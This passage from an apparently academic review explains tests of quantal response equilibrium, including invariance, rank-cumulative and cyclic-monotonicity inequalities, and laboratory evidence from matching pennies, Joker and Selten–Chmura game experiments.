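Up's payoff entry has risen by 8, but its expected payoff has fallen by 0.76. Row still plays Up more often because Down's expected payoff has fallen further. The responsiveness axiom doesn't apply directly here because it covers only a change in one expected payoff while the others stay fixed. In real experiments, all the expected payoffs nearly always change, so a usable test has to allow for that.

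### Holding the noise fixed

The usual solution is to assume invariance, meaning that a player's payoff shocks have the same distribution in every game. Some such assumption is necessary, because a researcher who can choose new shocks for each game can explain any behaviour across a series of games.

The main objection to invariance is that noise may grow with the stakes. Haile and colleagues cite some evidence that noise varies. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a fixed noise distribution in a 2002 study of auctions, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found in 2004 that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across games. Other researchers found that the best-fitting noise changed as players gained experience. But Haile and colleagues are not sure that noise should grow with the stakes, because noise that grew in proportion to payoff differences would make mistakes that lose a large payoff as common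 as mistakes that lose a small one.

A weaker assumption is enough if the experimenter changes only Column's payoffs. Row's payoff table then stays the same, but Row's expected payoffs still change because Column behaves differently. To test Row's choices, we need to assume only that Row's shocks don't depend on Column's payoffs, which is much easier to believe.

Another design removes actions and keeps the payoffs fixed. Suppose a player chooses action 3 with probability a from all three actions, b when only actions 2 and 3 are available, and c when only actions 1 and 3 are available. With fixed shocks, action 3 beats action 2 with probability b, beats action 1 with probability c, and beats both with probability a. It beats at least one of them with probability b + c − a, so this sum cannot exceed 1, and a cannot exceed b or c. The difficulty is again that the opponent may react to the missing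 action. Haile and colleagues suggest using games where this cannot happen, such as those in which the player moves first and the opponent sees the move before replying.

### Two inequalities for two games

For two games with the same actions, each action's expected payoff in each game can be calculated from the observed frequencies. The actions are then numbered by how much their expected payoffs rose from the first game to the second, starting with the largest rise. Haile and colleagues proved that invariance implies the rank-cumulative inequalities, under which the total probability of the first k actions cannot fall, whatever k is.

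To prove them, fix any shocks for which one of the first k actions has the highest total of payoff plus shock in the first game. In the second game, this action's total has risen by at least as much as the total of any action outside the first k, so it is still higher than all of those. Another of the first k actions may now have the highest total, but an outside action cannot. Since the shocks have the same distribution in both games, the probability of choosing one of the first k actions is at least as high in the second game as in the first.

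If only one action's payoff rises, that action ranks first, and the rank-cumulative inequality for k = 1 implies that its probability cannot fall. Responsiveness is therefore a special case of these inequalities, except that it requires the probability to rise strictly, which follows when the shocks have full support. The inequalities also apply when every payoff changes.

Melo and colleagues start from the average value of the winning total, φ(π), whose slopes are the choice probabilities σⱼ. For any given shocks, the highest of several totals is a convex function of the payoffs, and averaging over the shocks keeps it convex. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so

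φ(π′) ≥ φ(π) + Σⱼ σⱼ(π′ⱼ − πⱼ),

where π′ and σ′ are the payoffs and probabilities in the second game. The same inequality holds with the two games exchanged. Adding the two inequalities cancels φ and leaves

Σⱼ (π′ⱼ − πⱼ)(σ′ⱼ − σⱼ) ≥ 0.

This inequality is cyclic monotonicity for two games. It requires invariance because φ cancels only if it is the same function in both games. The inequality holds for any fixed shocks, and the entropy penalty gave its strict form for logit.

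Suppose the expected payoffs of three actions rise by 3, 2 and 0. The table shows three possible reactions. The rank-cumulative sums are the change in the probability of action 1 and the change in the combined probability of actions 1 and 2.

| Changes in the three probabilities | Rank-cumulative sums | Cyclic monotonicity sum |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10, +0.05, −0.15 | 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.40 |
| −0.10, +0.20, −0.10 | −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 |
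| −0.20, +0.10, +0.10 | −0.20 and −0.10 | −0.40 |

The reaction in the middle row satisfies cyclic monotonicity, but no fixed shocks could produce it, because the player chooses action 1 less often even though it gained the most. The cyclic monotonicity sum is a weighted total of the rank-cumulative sums, with the gaps between the payoff changes as weights. In the middle row it is 1 × (−0.10) + 2 × 0.10 = 0.10. So cyclic monotonicity holds whenever all the rank-cumulative inequalities hold, but the total can also be positive when one of the rank-cumulative sums is negative. Melo and colleagues state that cyclic monotonicity also implies the rank-cumulative inequalities, but the middle row is a counterexample. With two actions there is only one rank-cumulative sum, so the two tests are the same.

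### Longer cycles

The tangent argument also works for any number of games arranged in a loop. Write πᵐ and σᵐ for the payoffs and probabilities in game m, with the first game following the last. Adding the tangent inequalities around the loop gives

Σₘ Σⱼ (πᵐ⁺¹ⱼ − πᵐⱼ) σᵐⱼ ≤ 0.

The left side is the player's total gain from using each game's probabilities in the next game instead. If it is positive, the player could earn more by assigning the same mixed strategies to different games, which would involve no less randomness. For two games, this means swapping the two strategies.

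When there are only two actions, longer loops add no restrictions beyond those from pairs of games. A player's choice then depends only on the difference in payoff between the two actions. If every pair of games satisfies the inequality, the player chooses an action more often in games where its payoff advantage is larger. The highest probabilities then already go with the largest advantages, so reassigning probabilities among the games cannot raise the total payoff.

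With three actions there are two separate leads, and games no longer have a natural order. All pairs can then satisfy the inequality while a loop of three violates it:

| Game | Expected payoffs | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 5, 0 | 0.61, 0.32, 0.07 |
| B | 10, 6, 0 | 0.57, 0.31, 0.12 |
| C | 10, 5, 1 | 0.62, 0.27, 0.11 |

Swapping the probabilities of any two games would lower the player's total expected payoff by 0.03. But using A's probabilities in B, B's in C and C's in A would raise it by 0.03. This example already violates the rank-cumulative inequalities, because action 2's payoff rises the most from A to B, yet the player chooses it less often in B.

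### Testing rank-order separately

The rank-order axiom requires a different comparison. In each game, and for each pair of a player's actions, the data should satisfy

(πⱼ − πₖ)(σⱼ − σₖ) ≥ 0.

Because this inequality involves only one game, it doesn't require invariance, so the noise may differ from game to game. Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other. Fixed shocks with very unequal variances can satisfy cyclic monotonicity and violate rank-order, while shocks that grow quickly with the stakes can do the reverse. Melo and colleagues suggest testing cyclic monotonicity first and, if it is not rejected, checking rank-order in each game.

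### The Joker experiment

Melo and colleagues applied their test to the four Joker games, which differ only in Row's payoffs. Their subjects were 96 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, in three sessions. Subjects in one session played Games 1 and 2, those in another played Games 2 and 3, and those in the last played all four. They took both roles and played each game for 20 rounds, or 10 in the last session, with a new random partner every round.

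Four games form 6 pairs, 8 loops of three and 6 loops of four, which makes 20 inequalities for each role and 40 in total. Melo and colleagues computed the test statistic by dividing each violation by its standard error, squaring it and adding up the results. They found critical values by simulation, giving little weight to inequalities that held by a wide margin, which would otherwise raise the critical value and make real violations harder to detect.

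| Inequalities | Test statistic | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 68.2 | 30.0 |
| Row's 20 | 68.2 | 26.3 |
| Column's 20 | 0.0 | 6.8 |

Melo and colleagues therefore reject QRE in the pooled data, entirely because of Row's choices. Column's average choices satisfied every inequality.

The next table compares the frequencies with the regular QRE bounds. The expected payoffs follow from the opponent's average frequencies. Each list gives the values for card 1, card 2 and the Joker, in that order.

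| Game and player | Observed frequencies | Expected payoffs | Regular QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Row | 0.273, 0.349, 0.378 | 16.2, 16.5, 17.3 | all 1/3 |
| 1, Column | 0.325, 0.308, 0.367 | 23.0, 24.5, 22.4 | all 1/3 |
| 2, Row | 0.253, 0.304, 0.442 | 18.8, 17.2, 19.1 | cards 1 and 2 equal, below 0.333 |
| 2, Column | 0.359, 0.439, 0.202 | 23.9, 24.9, 21.2 | cards 1 and 2 equal, from 0.333 to 0.409 |
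| 3, Row | 0.340, 0.464, 0.196 | 20.3, 20.0, 18.4 | cards 1 and 2 equal, from 0.333 to 0.500 |
| 3, Column | 0.258, 0.323, 0.419 | 20.7, 23.2, 26.1 | cards 1 and 2 equal, from 0.267 to 0.333 |
| 4, Row | 0.473, 0.220, 0.307 | 17.8, 19.7, 17.3 | card 2 and Joker equal, below 0.333 |
| 4, Column | 0.487, 0.147, 0.366 | 25.6, 20.5, 23.9 | card 1 and Joker equal, from 0.333 to 0.400 |

None of the exact equalities holds. If we average the two frequencies that should be equal, the averages for Games 2 and 3 fall within the bounds, and so does Row's average in Game 4. Column's average in Game 4 is 0.43, which is slightly too high.

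Column's choices follow the ranking of expected payoffs in Games 2, 3 and 4. In Game 1 they reverse it completely, although the payoffs there differ by only about 2 points. Row's choices follow the ranking in Game 1, but two cards are in the wrong order in Games 2 and 3, and Row chose the best card least often in Game 4.

Game 4 also explains the failure of cyclic monotonicity. With these average frequencies, 7 of Row's 20 inequalities fail, and all 7 involve Game 4. In that game Row gets 20 instead of 10 when both players choose card 1, and Row chose that card 47 percent of the time. But Column chose it 49 percent of the time, so Row would have earned more from card 2, which pays 30 against card 1. Row would have gained 0.39 points in total by swapping its frequencies in Games 3 and 4.

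Melo and colleagues suggest that subjects reacted to changes in their own payoffs without fully seeing how these should affect their play. Noise that grew with Row's payoffs could also have caused a rejection for Row alone, because Row's test requires full invariance. Column's payoffs never changed, so Column's test requires only the weaker assumption that shocks don't depend on the opponent's payoffs. But overreaction to the improved card seems more likely, since more noise would normally bring the frequencies closer together, and in Game 4 they were far apart and in the wrong order.

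### Pooling, risk and multiple equilibria

Melo and colleagues attribute much of the pooled rejection to differences between subjects and between roles. Differences in noise cannot fully explain the rejection, because none of the 40 inequalities compares Row with Column, and for given expected payoffs the inequalities are linear in the choice probabilities. If every subject in a group satisfies them, the group average does too. Pooling is a problem here mainly because different people played different games. Only the last session played Game 4, and its members may have differed from those in the other sessions.

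Melo and colleagues tested the quantal response hypothesis separately for each of 96 subjects and rejected it for 29 at the 5 percent level, when chance alone should produce about 5 rejections. This test used each subject's own choices in the other role as a stand-in for the opponent's. With the opponents' actual choices, they rejected the hypothesis for 7 subjects as Row and 16 as Column. With the beliefs that subjects reported, they rejected it for 5 of 59 subjects as Row and 10 of 61 as Column.

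Most subjects passed, but the test could not easily have detected violations with so little data per person. Each subject in the first two sessions provided only one pair of games for each role, with at most 20 choices per game split between the roles. The simulations in which the test had good power used at least 250 plays of each game. The amount of data may explain the contrast between the pooled and individual results as much as differences between people do.

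Attitudes to risk do not explain the rejection. Column always receives either 10 or 30, and with only two possible payoffs, every increasing utility function gives the same comparisons up to scale. For Row, Melo and colleagues recalculated the test with the utility function x^(1−r), using values of r from 0 (no risk aversion) to 0.99. The pooled results did not change, and the number of individual rejections stayed at about 21, though at r = 0 it should have matched the 29 in the main results. Even with logarithmic utility, which is more risk-averse still, card 2 remains Row's best choice in Game 4.

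The test also assumes that all subjects played the same equilibrium of each game. If different groups played different equilibria, the average of their choices might violate cyclic monotonicity even though each group was in a QRE. This is unlikely here because subjects changed partners every round, which would have made it hard for groups to coordinate on different equilibria. It would be a more serious problem in coordination games.

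### Matching pennies with unknown utility and noise

The Joker test allows any fixed shocks but needs a known utility function. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a Bank of Canada working paper, drop this requirement as well. Their game has the following payoffs in euros, where A and B vary from round to round:

| | Left | Right |
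|---|---|---|
| **Up** | A, 8 | 8, 16 |
| **Down** | 8, B | 16, 8 |

Their test works by holding A fixed and varying B. Row's utilities then stay the same, but Column's probability of Left, p, changes. Since expected utility is linear in p, Row's lead of Up over Down is a + bp for some unknown numbers a and b. Let F(x) be the probability that Row plays Up when its lead is x. In a QRE, Row's probability q of playing Up satisfies

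F⁻¹(q) = a + bp.

As B varies, the observed pairs of p and q trace out part of F. Repeating this with another value of A gives a second curve for F, and under invariance the two curves must agree where they overlap. If they don't, no combination of a utility function and fixed shocks can explain Row's choices. The same argument applies to Column when A varies.

In December 2022, 100 students at the University of Vienna each played 200 rounds in a fixed role, with random rematching within groups of ten. A and B each took 20 values between 10 and 48, giving 400 different games. Both players showed the own-payoff effect. Each extra euro raised the odds of the improved action by about 3 percent for Row and 5 percent for Column. When the other player's payoff changed, each player's choices also moved in the direction regular QRE predicts.

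For the test, Hoelzemann and colleagues fitted a QRE and then allowed an extra bias in the players' leads for about half of the payoff combinations. This bias should be zero in a QRE. The table gives the test statistic for all participants together and the approximate share of individuals for whom the test rejected quantal response at the 5 percent level.

| Utility | Shocks | Statistic, all participants | Individuals rejected |
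|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in money | Logit | 245.7 | 70% |
| Flexible | Logit | 181.5 | 50% |
| Linear in money | Flexible | 94.7 | 50% |
| Flexible | Flexible | 93.8 | 30% |

For the participants as a whole, the test statistic exceeds the 5 percent critical value of 12.6 under every specification, so the test rejects QRE. With 10,000 choices per role, however, the test can detect small departures from QRE. When the shocks were flexible, QRE achieved more than 90 percent of the possible improvement in fit over random choice. Flexible shocks reduced the statistic far more than flexible utility did, so the logit formula was a larger problem than the assumption of risk neutrality. The estimated shocks included more small and very large errors than logit implies, and fewer moderate ones.

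The estimates also show a bias toward the action at the top of the screen, worth about 3 euros. As with the habit rule, a player with this bias can be perfectly responsive and still violate rank-order. Hoelzemann and colleagues allow shocks with a nonzero mean, so their test doesn't treat this bias as evidence against quantal response. Their finding that quantal response was not rejected for 70 percent of participants therefore supports responsiveness with fixed noise, but it doesn't show that these participants obeyed rank-order.

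A rejection rate of 30 percent is still too high to come from false rejections alone. In simulations with 200 rounds, the test wrongly rejected 8 to 13 percent of players who responded to their opponent's true probabilities. It correctly rejected more than 90 percent of simulated players who misjudged a more sophisticated opponent. If the same rates apply to the students, roughly a quarter of them did not fit the theory, even when each was allowed a separate utility function and shocks. The test doesn't show why, but they might have had mistaken beliefs, cared about the other player's earnings, or had noise that changed with the payoffs. In an extension, Hoelzemann and colleagues relax invariance by letting a player's shocks depend on that player's own payoffs but not on the opponent's.

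### Tests from 2025 and 2026

When players have private information, a researcher can check how choices vary with expected payoffs within one game, because each type of player faces different payoffs. Friedman and Gonçalves published their tests for such games in 2025 and applied them to data from Carrillo and Palfrey's 2009 experiment on the compromise game.

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) compares logit with a more general version of QRE in twelve games from an experiment by Selten and Chmura. It measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and observed distributions are identical. The mean divergence is 0.0040 for the general version and 0.0093 for logit, and the general version's best variant fits better than every other model in nine of the games. This is further evidence against the logit formula, but a comparison of fit does not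 show whether logit's worse fit comes from a failure of responsiveness, the wrong shape of noise, or incorrect beliefs.

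## Experiments on matching pennies

Most laboratory evidence on QRE comes from matching pennies games with one or two altered payoffs. Each player has only two actions, so it is easy to see whether average choices fall in the regular QRE region. They usually do, and players usually choose an action more often when its payoff rises. Logit QRE with a single fixed precision fits the data much worse.

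### The own-payoff effect

Ochs ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 1995. Row received X if the players chose Up and Left, and 1 if they chose Down and Right. Column received 1 whenever Row received nothing. X was 1, 4 or 9, depending on the game. Sixteen subjects played each game for 56 to 64 rounds, keeping the same role but playing against randomly matched partners. The Nash probability of Up is 0.5 in all three games, while that of Left falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.1 as X rises.

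*Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reviews these results. Row played Up more often when X was higher, which is the own-payoff effect. Column shifted toward Right, but less than the Nash equilibrium predicts, so the averages for X = 4 and X = 9 lie in the regular QRE rectangle. The logit equilibrium fitted to Ochs's data predicts the right direction of change but too large an increase in Up, as if subjects undervalued the high payoff.

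Goeree and Holt found a much larger effect in a 2001 study of games that subjects played only once. Twenty-five pairs of students played three versions of matching pennies. Every payoff was either 40 or 80 cents, except Row's payoff at Up and Left, which differed between versions.

| Row's payoff at Up and Left | Nash q, p | Observed q, p |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.48 |
| 320 | 0.50, 0.13 | 0.96, 0.16 |
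| 44 | 0.50, 0.91 | 0.08, 0.80 |

The last two results lie inside their regular QRE rectangles, and the first is within sampling error of the even mix. QRE's success here is surprising because these players had no chance to learn how others behave. But the result for 320 does not fit a model with equal noise in both roles. At the observed frequencies, Up was worth only 11 cents more than Down, yet 96 percent of Row players chose it. Right was worth 37 cents more than Left, but only 84 percent of Column players chose it. Row players may have failed to foresee how rarely Column would play Left. With only 25 pairs, though, the estimated frequency of 0.16 for Left is rough, and a slightly higher true frequency would make Up much more attractive.

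### Multiplying the payoffs

*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) reports an experiment that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber designed to test how logit responds to payoff size. Eight groups of 12 Caltech students each played two of four games, for 50 rounds per game, with random partners.

Row receives one prize at (Up, Left) and another at (Down, Right), and Column receives a prize at each of the other two outcomes. All other payoffs are zero. The table lists the prizes in cents and the observed frequencies averaged over sessions. Its last column gives the logit equilibrium at λ = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration.

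| Game | Row's prizes | Column's prize | Nash q, p | Observed q, p | Logit q, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 and 10 | 10 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.23 | 0.83, 0.42 |
| B | 90 and 10 | 40 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.63, 0.24 | 0.72, 0.29 |
| C | 360 and 40 | 40 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.59, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.19 |
| D | 40 and 10 | 10 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.33 | 0.66, 0.46 |

Games A and D test the own-payoff effect, since they differ only in Row's larger prize. Row played Up more often in A than in D, and Column played Left less often, as regular QRE predicts. In one of the two groups that played both games, Row played Up 64 percent of the time in A and 46 percent in D. In the other, Row played Up 68 percent of the time in A and 64 percent in D. The averages for all four games lie inside the regular QRE rectangle, as do 15 of the 16 session averages. The exception is the session of game D in which Row played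 Up only 46 percent of the time.

Games A, B and C test the effect of scale. B multiplies Column's payoffs by four, and C then multiplies Row's by four. These changes do not affect the Nash equilibrium, but they should affect logit players, who choose the better action more often when payoff differences grow. From A to B, Column should respond more strongly to Row's preference for Up and play Left less often. Up then becomes less attractive, so Row should play it less often too. From B to C, Row should play Up more often, and Column should again play Left less often.

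Neither pattern appeared. Column's frequency of Left rose slightly at each step, and Row's frequency of Up fell from B to C. These changes were small compared with the differences between sessions. In game C, for example, the session averages for Left ranged from 0.16 to 0.39. But the predicted changes are large at λ = 0.05, and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found little support for them.

This prediction requires translation invariance as well as responsiveness, because multiplying a player's payoffs changes the expected payoffs of both actions at once. Under translation invariance, only the difference between the expected payoffs matters. The power rule depends on their ratio instead, so it predicts identical behaviour in A, B and C. With r = 1, it gives Left a probability of 0.25 in these games and 0.33 in D, very close to the data, but its probabilities for Up, 0.75 and 0.67, are too high.

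### People with different precision

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber kept the logit rule but let precision differ from person to person. This version fitted significantly better. *Homogeneity Bias* notes that most experimenters estimate one logit parameter from a whole pool of subjects, even though we should expect people in a large population to behave differently from one another.

A small example shows why this matters when payoffs are rescaled. Suppose half the players have a λ of 0.2 and half have a λ of 5. When the better action leads by 1, they choose it 77 percent of the time on average, the same as a population in which everyone has a λ of 1.2. If the lead rises to 4, the uniform population would choose the better action 99 percent of the time, but the mixed population would choose it only 84 percent of the time, because the players with a λ of 5 were already choosing almost perfectly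 and those with a λ of 0.2 still make many mistakes.

Although each of these players follows a logit rule, their average choice probabilities do not. *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* (Golman 2011) proves a more general result. A mixed population always has a representative agent, an imaginary player whose choice probabilities equal the population's average. But except in rare cases, that agent's payoff shocks cannot be independent and identically distributed across actions, even if every individual's are.

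The averages still satisfy both axioms. If every person chooses an action more often when its payoff rises, so does the group, and the same is true of choosing better actions more often than worse ones. Differences in precision can therefore explain why a single λ fails even when responsiveness and rank-order hold. These differences make the scale effects smaller but cannot reverse their direction.

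### Safe and risky actions

Goeree and colleagues proposed risk aversion instead. They tested it with a game in which each player has a safe action, paying 160 or 200 cents, and a risky action, paying 10 or 370.

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Up (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Let p be the probability that Column plays Left and q the probability that Row plays Up. If players care only about average money, Up is better for Row when p is below 0.47, and Left is better for Column when q is above 0.53. Suppose p were above 1/2. Rank-order would then require Left to be better for Column, so q would have to be above 0.53. But Down is better for Row when p is above 0.47, so rank-order would also require q to be below 1/2. This is a contradiction, so every regular QRE has p at or below 1/2. The set of regular QRE covers only about 3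 percent of the square of possible (p, q) pairs.

Sixty-eight students at Virginia, Caltech and Pasadena City College played the game for 10 rounds in six sessions. Row played Up 47 percent of the time and Column played Left 65 percent of the time, which is far outside the region that risk-neutral QRE allows. Column played Left more than half the time in every session. This is the clearest failure of risk-neutral QRE in these experiments, though it does not test the own-payoff effect because students played only one version of the game.

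Only Column's choices violate rank-order. Column chose Left more often than Right, although Right paid about 20 cents more at the observed frequencies, while Row correctly favoured Down. To see whether risk aversion could explain this, Goeree and colleagues used the utility function x^(1−r). They estimated r = 0.31 from ten choices the same students made between lotteries built from the game's payoffs, rather than from play in the game itself. At that value, Left has a higher expected utility for Column than Right, and Down is still better for Row, so both players satisfy rank-order in utility.

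Risk aversion also helps explain behavior in the earlier games. Goeree and colleagues estimated r at 0.42 for Ochs's games, 0.44 for the safe and risky game, and 0.43 for games A to D. With r = 0.43, a prize of 90 cents is worth 3.5 times as much as a prize of 10 cents, rather than 9 times. This makes Up less attractive and brings the predicted own-payoff effect close to the data. Multiplying a prize by four multiplies its utility by only 2.2, and in the fitted model the move from game B to game C has almost no net effect.

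The estimates of risk aversion are stable across games, but they may measure something else. Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets for a cash prize. A player who maximises expected utility should want as many tickets as possible on average, however cautious they are about money. Yet the estimate for his games is almost the same as the others. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the procedure failed to remove risk aversion. Subjects may instead value large numbers less than proportionally, whether the numbers represent tickets or cents.

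A model in which players misweight probabilities fits Ochs's data about as well as one with risk aversion. However, it requires players to underweight small probabilities, whereas psychologists usually find that people overweight them. The noise estimates differ widely between the three experiments even after correcting for risk aversion. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff units, subjects and procedures are the cause.

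### Twelve games with two asymmetric players

Column's payoffs were symmetric in all the experiments described above except the safe and risky game. Selten and Chmura (2008) ran a larger study in which both players had asymmetric payoffs. They divided 864 subjects into groups of eight, and each group played one of twelve games for 200 rounds, with random rematching within the group.

Six of the games are constant-sum, meaning the two payoffs add up to the same number at every outcome. In one of them, the payoffs are 10, 8 at Up and Left; 0, 18 at Up and Right; 9, 9 at Down and Left; and 10, 8 at Down and Right. Each of the other six adds a constant to Row's two payoffs against Right and to Column's two payoffs against Up. This raises the payoffs from a player's two actions by the same amount, so it changes neither the difference between them nor the Nash equilibrium.

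| Nash q, p | Observed in the constant-sum game | Observed with constants added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.091, 0.909 | 0.079, 0.690 | 0.141, 0.564 |
| 0.182, 0.727 | 0.217, 0.527 | 0.250, 0.586 |
| 0.273, 0.909 | 0.163, 0.793 | 0.254, 0.827 |
| 0.364, 0.818 | 0.286, 0.736 | 0.366, 0.699 |
| 0.364, 0.727 | 0.327, 0.664 | 0.331, 0.652 |
| 0.455, 0.636 | 0.445, 0.596 | 0.439, 0.604 |

In all twelve games, Row played Down and Column played Left more than half the time. For such play to be a regular QRE, the frequencies of Up and Left must both be below their Nash values. The frequency of Left was below its Nash value in every game, but the frequency of Up was clearly too high in both games of the second row and in the first game with constants added. It was also too high in another game, but only by 0.002. In the three games with clear violations, Column favoured Left although Right had a slightly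 higher expected payoff, by at most 0.75 points in games with payoffs of around 10.

Some pairs of games also test the own-payoff effect. The only change from the fourth row to the fifth is that Up gains one point relative to Down. Nash equilibrium predicts the same q in both. Row played Up more often in the constant-sum version, as regular QRE predicts if only payoff differences matter, but less often in the other version. Left gains two points relative to Right from the first row to the third, and again from the second to the fifth. Column played Left more often in all four of these comparisons, so the effect appears in five of the six comparisons overall.

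The added constants test translation invariance. Logit and every other model with fixed payoff shocks predict the same behaviour in both columns of the table. Behaviour was nearly the same in the last two rows but not in the first, where the share of Left choices fell from 69 to 56 percent. In five of the six pairs, Row chose the less popular action more often after the constants raised the payoffs. Errors that grow with the level of payoffs, as in the power rule, would have this effect.

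### How many games fit

Friedman and Mauersberger reanalysed these twelve games together with games A to D. For each game and theory, they found the point closest to the data that the theory permits and tested whether it could have generated the observed choices.

| Theory | Games not rejected at the 5 percent level | Average distance from the data | Average share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
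| Regular QRE | 14 of 16 (88%) | 0.009 | 18.3% |
| Symmetric QRE | 10 of 16 (63%) | 0.036 | 7.6% |
| Logit QRE | 5 of 16 (31%) | 0.064 | a curve |

The average distance for Nash equilibrium is 0.147, so even logit fits much better. Regular QRE fits best because it allows the widest range of average choices, but this did not guarantee a good fit. If average choices were random, we would expect about 3 of the 16 to lie in its region, but 13 lie inside it or within rounding of its edge.

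Symmetric QRE requires the player with more at stake to choose the better action more often. Friedman and Mauersberger rejected it in only 3 of the 12 Selten–Chmura games, but in 3 of the 4 games A to D. In all four of the latter, the player with less at stake chose the better action more often. In game A, for example, at the observed frequencies, Up paid Row about 13 cents more on average than Down, while Right paid Column only about 3 cents more than Left. Yet Row chose Up 64 percent of the time and Column chose Right 77 percent of the time.

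Friedman and Mauersberger attribute this to Column's easier decision, since Row has to weigh an unlikely large prize against a likely small one.

Risk aversion offers another explanation. With r = 0.43, the large prize loses so much value that Row's stakes in utility are smaller than Column's in all four games. The average choices then satisfy the conditions for symmetric QRE. The data therefore do not show whether Row responded more noisily or had less to gain from choosing well than the money payoffs suggest.

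The October 2026 paper *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* extends the Selten–Chmura games to AI systems, with 201,600 one-shot decisions from six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Its more general model fits play between AI systems better than logit does, with a mean divergence 3 percent lower. Logit's divergence is 11 percent lower for play between people and AI systems, but no person played against an AI system. The researchers constructed these data by combining separate human and AI frequencies. Both models fit AI play far worse than human play. The paper compares only how well the models fit the data used to estimate them, and does not test responsiveness or rank-order.

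### Noise in beliefs

In noisy-belief equilibrium, which Friedman (2022) introduced in *Stochastic Equilibria*, players always best respond to their beliefs about the opponent, but those beliefs vary randomly. Two axioms replace responsiveness and rank-order. The first requires the whole distribution of beliefs to shift toward an action when the opponent plays it more often. The second requires the median belief to be correct.

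In a single matching pennies game, noisy-belief equilibrium permits the same region as regular QRE, but their predictions can differ when payoffs are rescaled. In game A, Row prefers Up whenever Row's belief about p is above 0.10. The probability of Up is therefore the share of Row's beliefs above 0.10, which depends only on how often Column plays Left. Multiplying Row's payoffs by four changes neither the cutoff nor the distribution of beliefs, so noisy-belief equilibrium predicts the same behaviour in A, B and C, close to what was observed.

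The theory also predicts no change when the experimenter adds a constant to the payoffs of both of a player's actions. QRE cannot be unaffected by both adding constants and multiplying payoffs. If adding constants has no effect, the choice between two actions depends only on the difference between their payoffs. If multiplying payoffs has no effect either, the player must choose the better action with the same probability however large the difference is, which violates responsiveness.

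The lack of a scale effect in games A to C favours noisy beliefs over risk-neutral logit, but does not rule out QRE with risk aversion or the power rule. The Selten–Chmura games are evidence against both noisy beliefs and logit, because the added constants should not have affected behaviour under either theory.

Noisy beliefs alone also can't explain behavior in games where one action is always worse. In the congestion game, a player who best responds goes to location 1 whatever they believe. Friedman and Ward note in the 2019 version of their paper that many experiments contradict this kind of prediction. People sometimes choose actions that no belief could justify, so at least part of the noise must be in their choices.

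### Choices compared with stated beliefs

Friedman and Ward asked subjects for their beliefs, which makes it possible to separate poor responses from wrong beliefs. In their matching pennies games, X, Row's prize at Up and Left, was 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1 depending on the game, and every other prize was 20.

In the main treatment, 110 students at Columbia and Barnard first played each of these games twice. They then played each game five more times. Each time, they stated the probability that a randomly chosen opponent from the first stage had played a particular action, and then chose their own action against such an opponent. They received no feedback until the end. Each payoff point gave a 1 percent chance of winning 10 dollars, and students received a separate payment for accurate beliefs.

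First-stage choices were mostly in the regular QRE region, although the choices for X = 40 were significantly outside it. The frequencies were similar to those in Ochs's games and in games A to D, where subjects had played one game many times with feedback.

To test the axioms, Friedman and Ward calculated expected payoffs from each subject's own stated belief. Responsiveness held. Subjects chose an action more often when a change in belief made it more attractive, even if the change did not alter which action was best.

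The evidence on rank-order depends on how subjects value points. In the 2019 version, Friedman and Ward reported that Row players violated the axiom over certain ranges of beliefs. If X is 5 and Row thinks Column will play Left 75 percent of the time, Up is worth 3.75 points on average and Down is worth 5, but Down yields nothing three times out of four. Row players tended to avoid the action with the higher average payoff in cases like this.

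If the value of points grows more slowly than their number, Up can be the better choice. With square-root utility, for example, Row should switch to Up when the belief about Left exceeds 0.67 rather than 0.80. The 2024 version of Friedman and Ward's paper reports support for rank-order in terms of expected utility. As in Ochs's experiment, the payoffs were chances of winning a fixed prize, so ordinary risk aversion about money cannot explain the curvature of utility.

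The assumption of correct beliefs failed more clearly than either axiom about choice. Beliefs moved in the right direction from game to game but were not correct on average. Column players greatly exaggerated the own-payoff effect, expecting Row to play Up almost always when X was large and Down almost always when X was small. Row players made a smaller error in the other direction, with beliefs slightly too close to one half.

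Column players chose the best response to their stated beliefs 85 percent of the time, but Row players did so only 64 percent of the time. This supports Friedman and Mauersberger's view that Column has the easier decision. But the calculation assumes that utility is linear in points, so some of Row's apparent mistakes may reflect nonlinear utility. Row players' beliefs also varied more, both between people and when the same person faced the same game again.

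Asking Row players for their beliefs may have changed how they played. After stating a belief, they were less likely to choose the action that their own payoffs made attractive. By contrast, another 54 students played both stages without stating beliefs, and their behaviour did not change. Friedman and Ward suggest that being asked for beliefs made Row players think harder about Column. The beliefs they reported may therefore be more sophisticated than those behind their first-stage choices. This makes the evidence on the accuracy of Row's beliefs less certain, but matters less for the tests of choice, which compare each belief with the action that followed it.

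Column's exaggerated beliefs might also explain part of the pattern in games A to D. A Column player who overestimates how often Row plays Up expects to gain more from Right, and so chooses it more often. In game D, Column's perceived stakes would match Row's actual stakes if Column believed that Row played Up about 81 percent of the time, rather than the true 55 percent. But exaggerated beliefs cannot fully explain game A, because even a Column player who was certain of Up would expect to gain only 10 cents from choosing Right, less than Row's 13.
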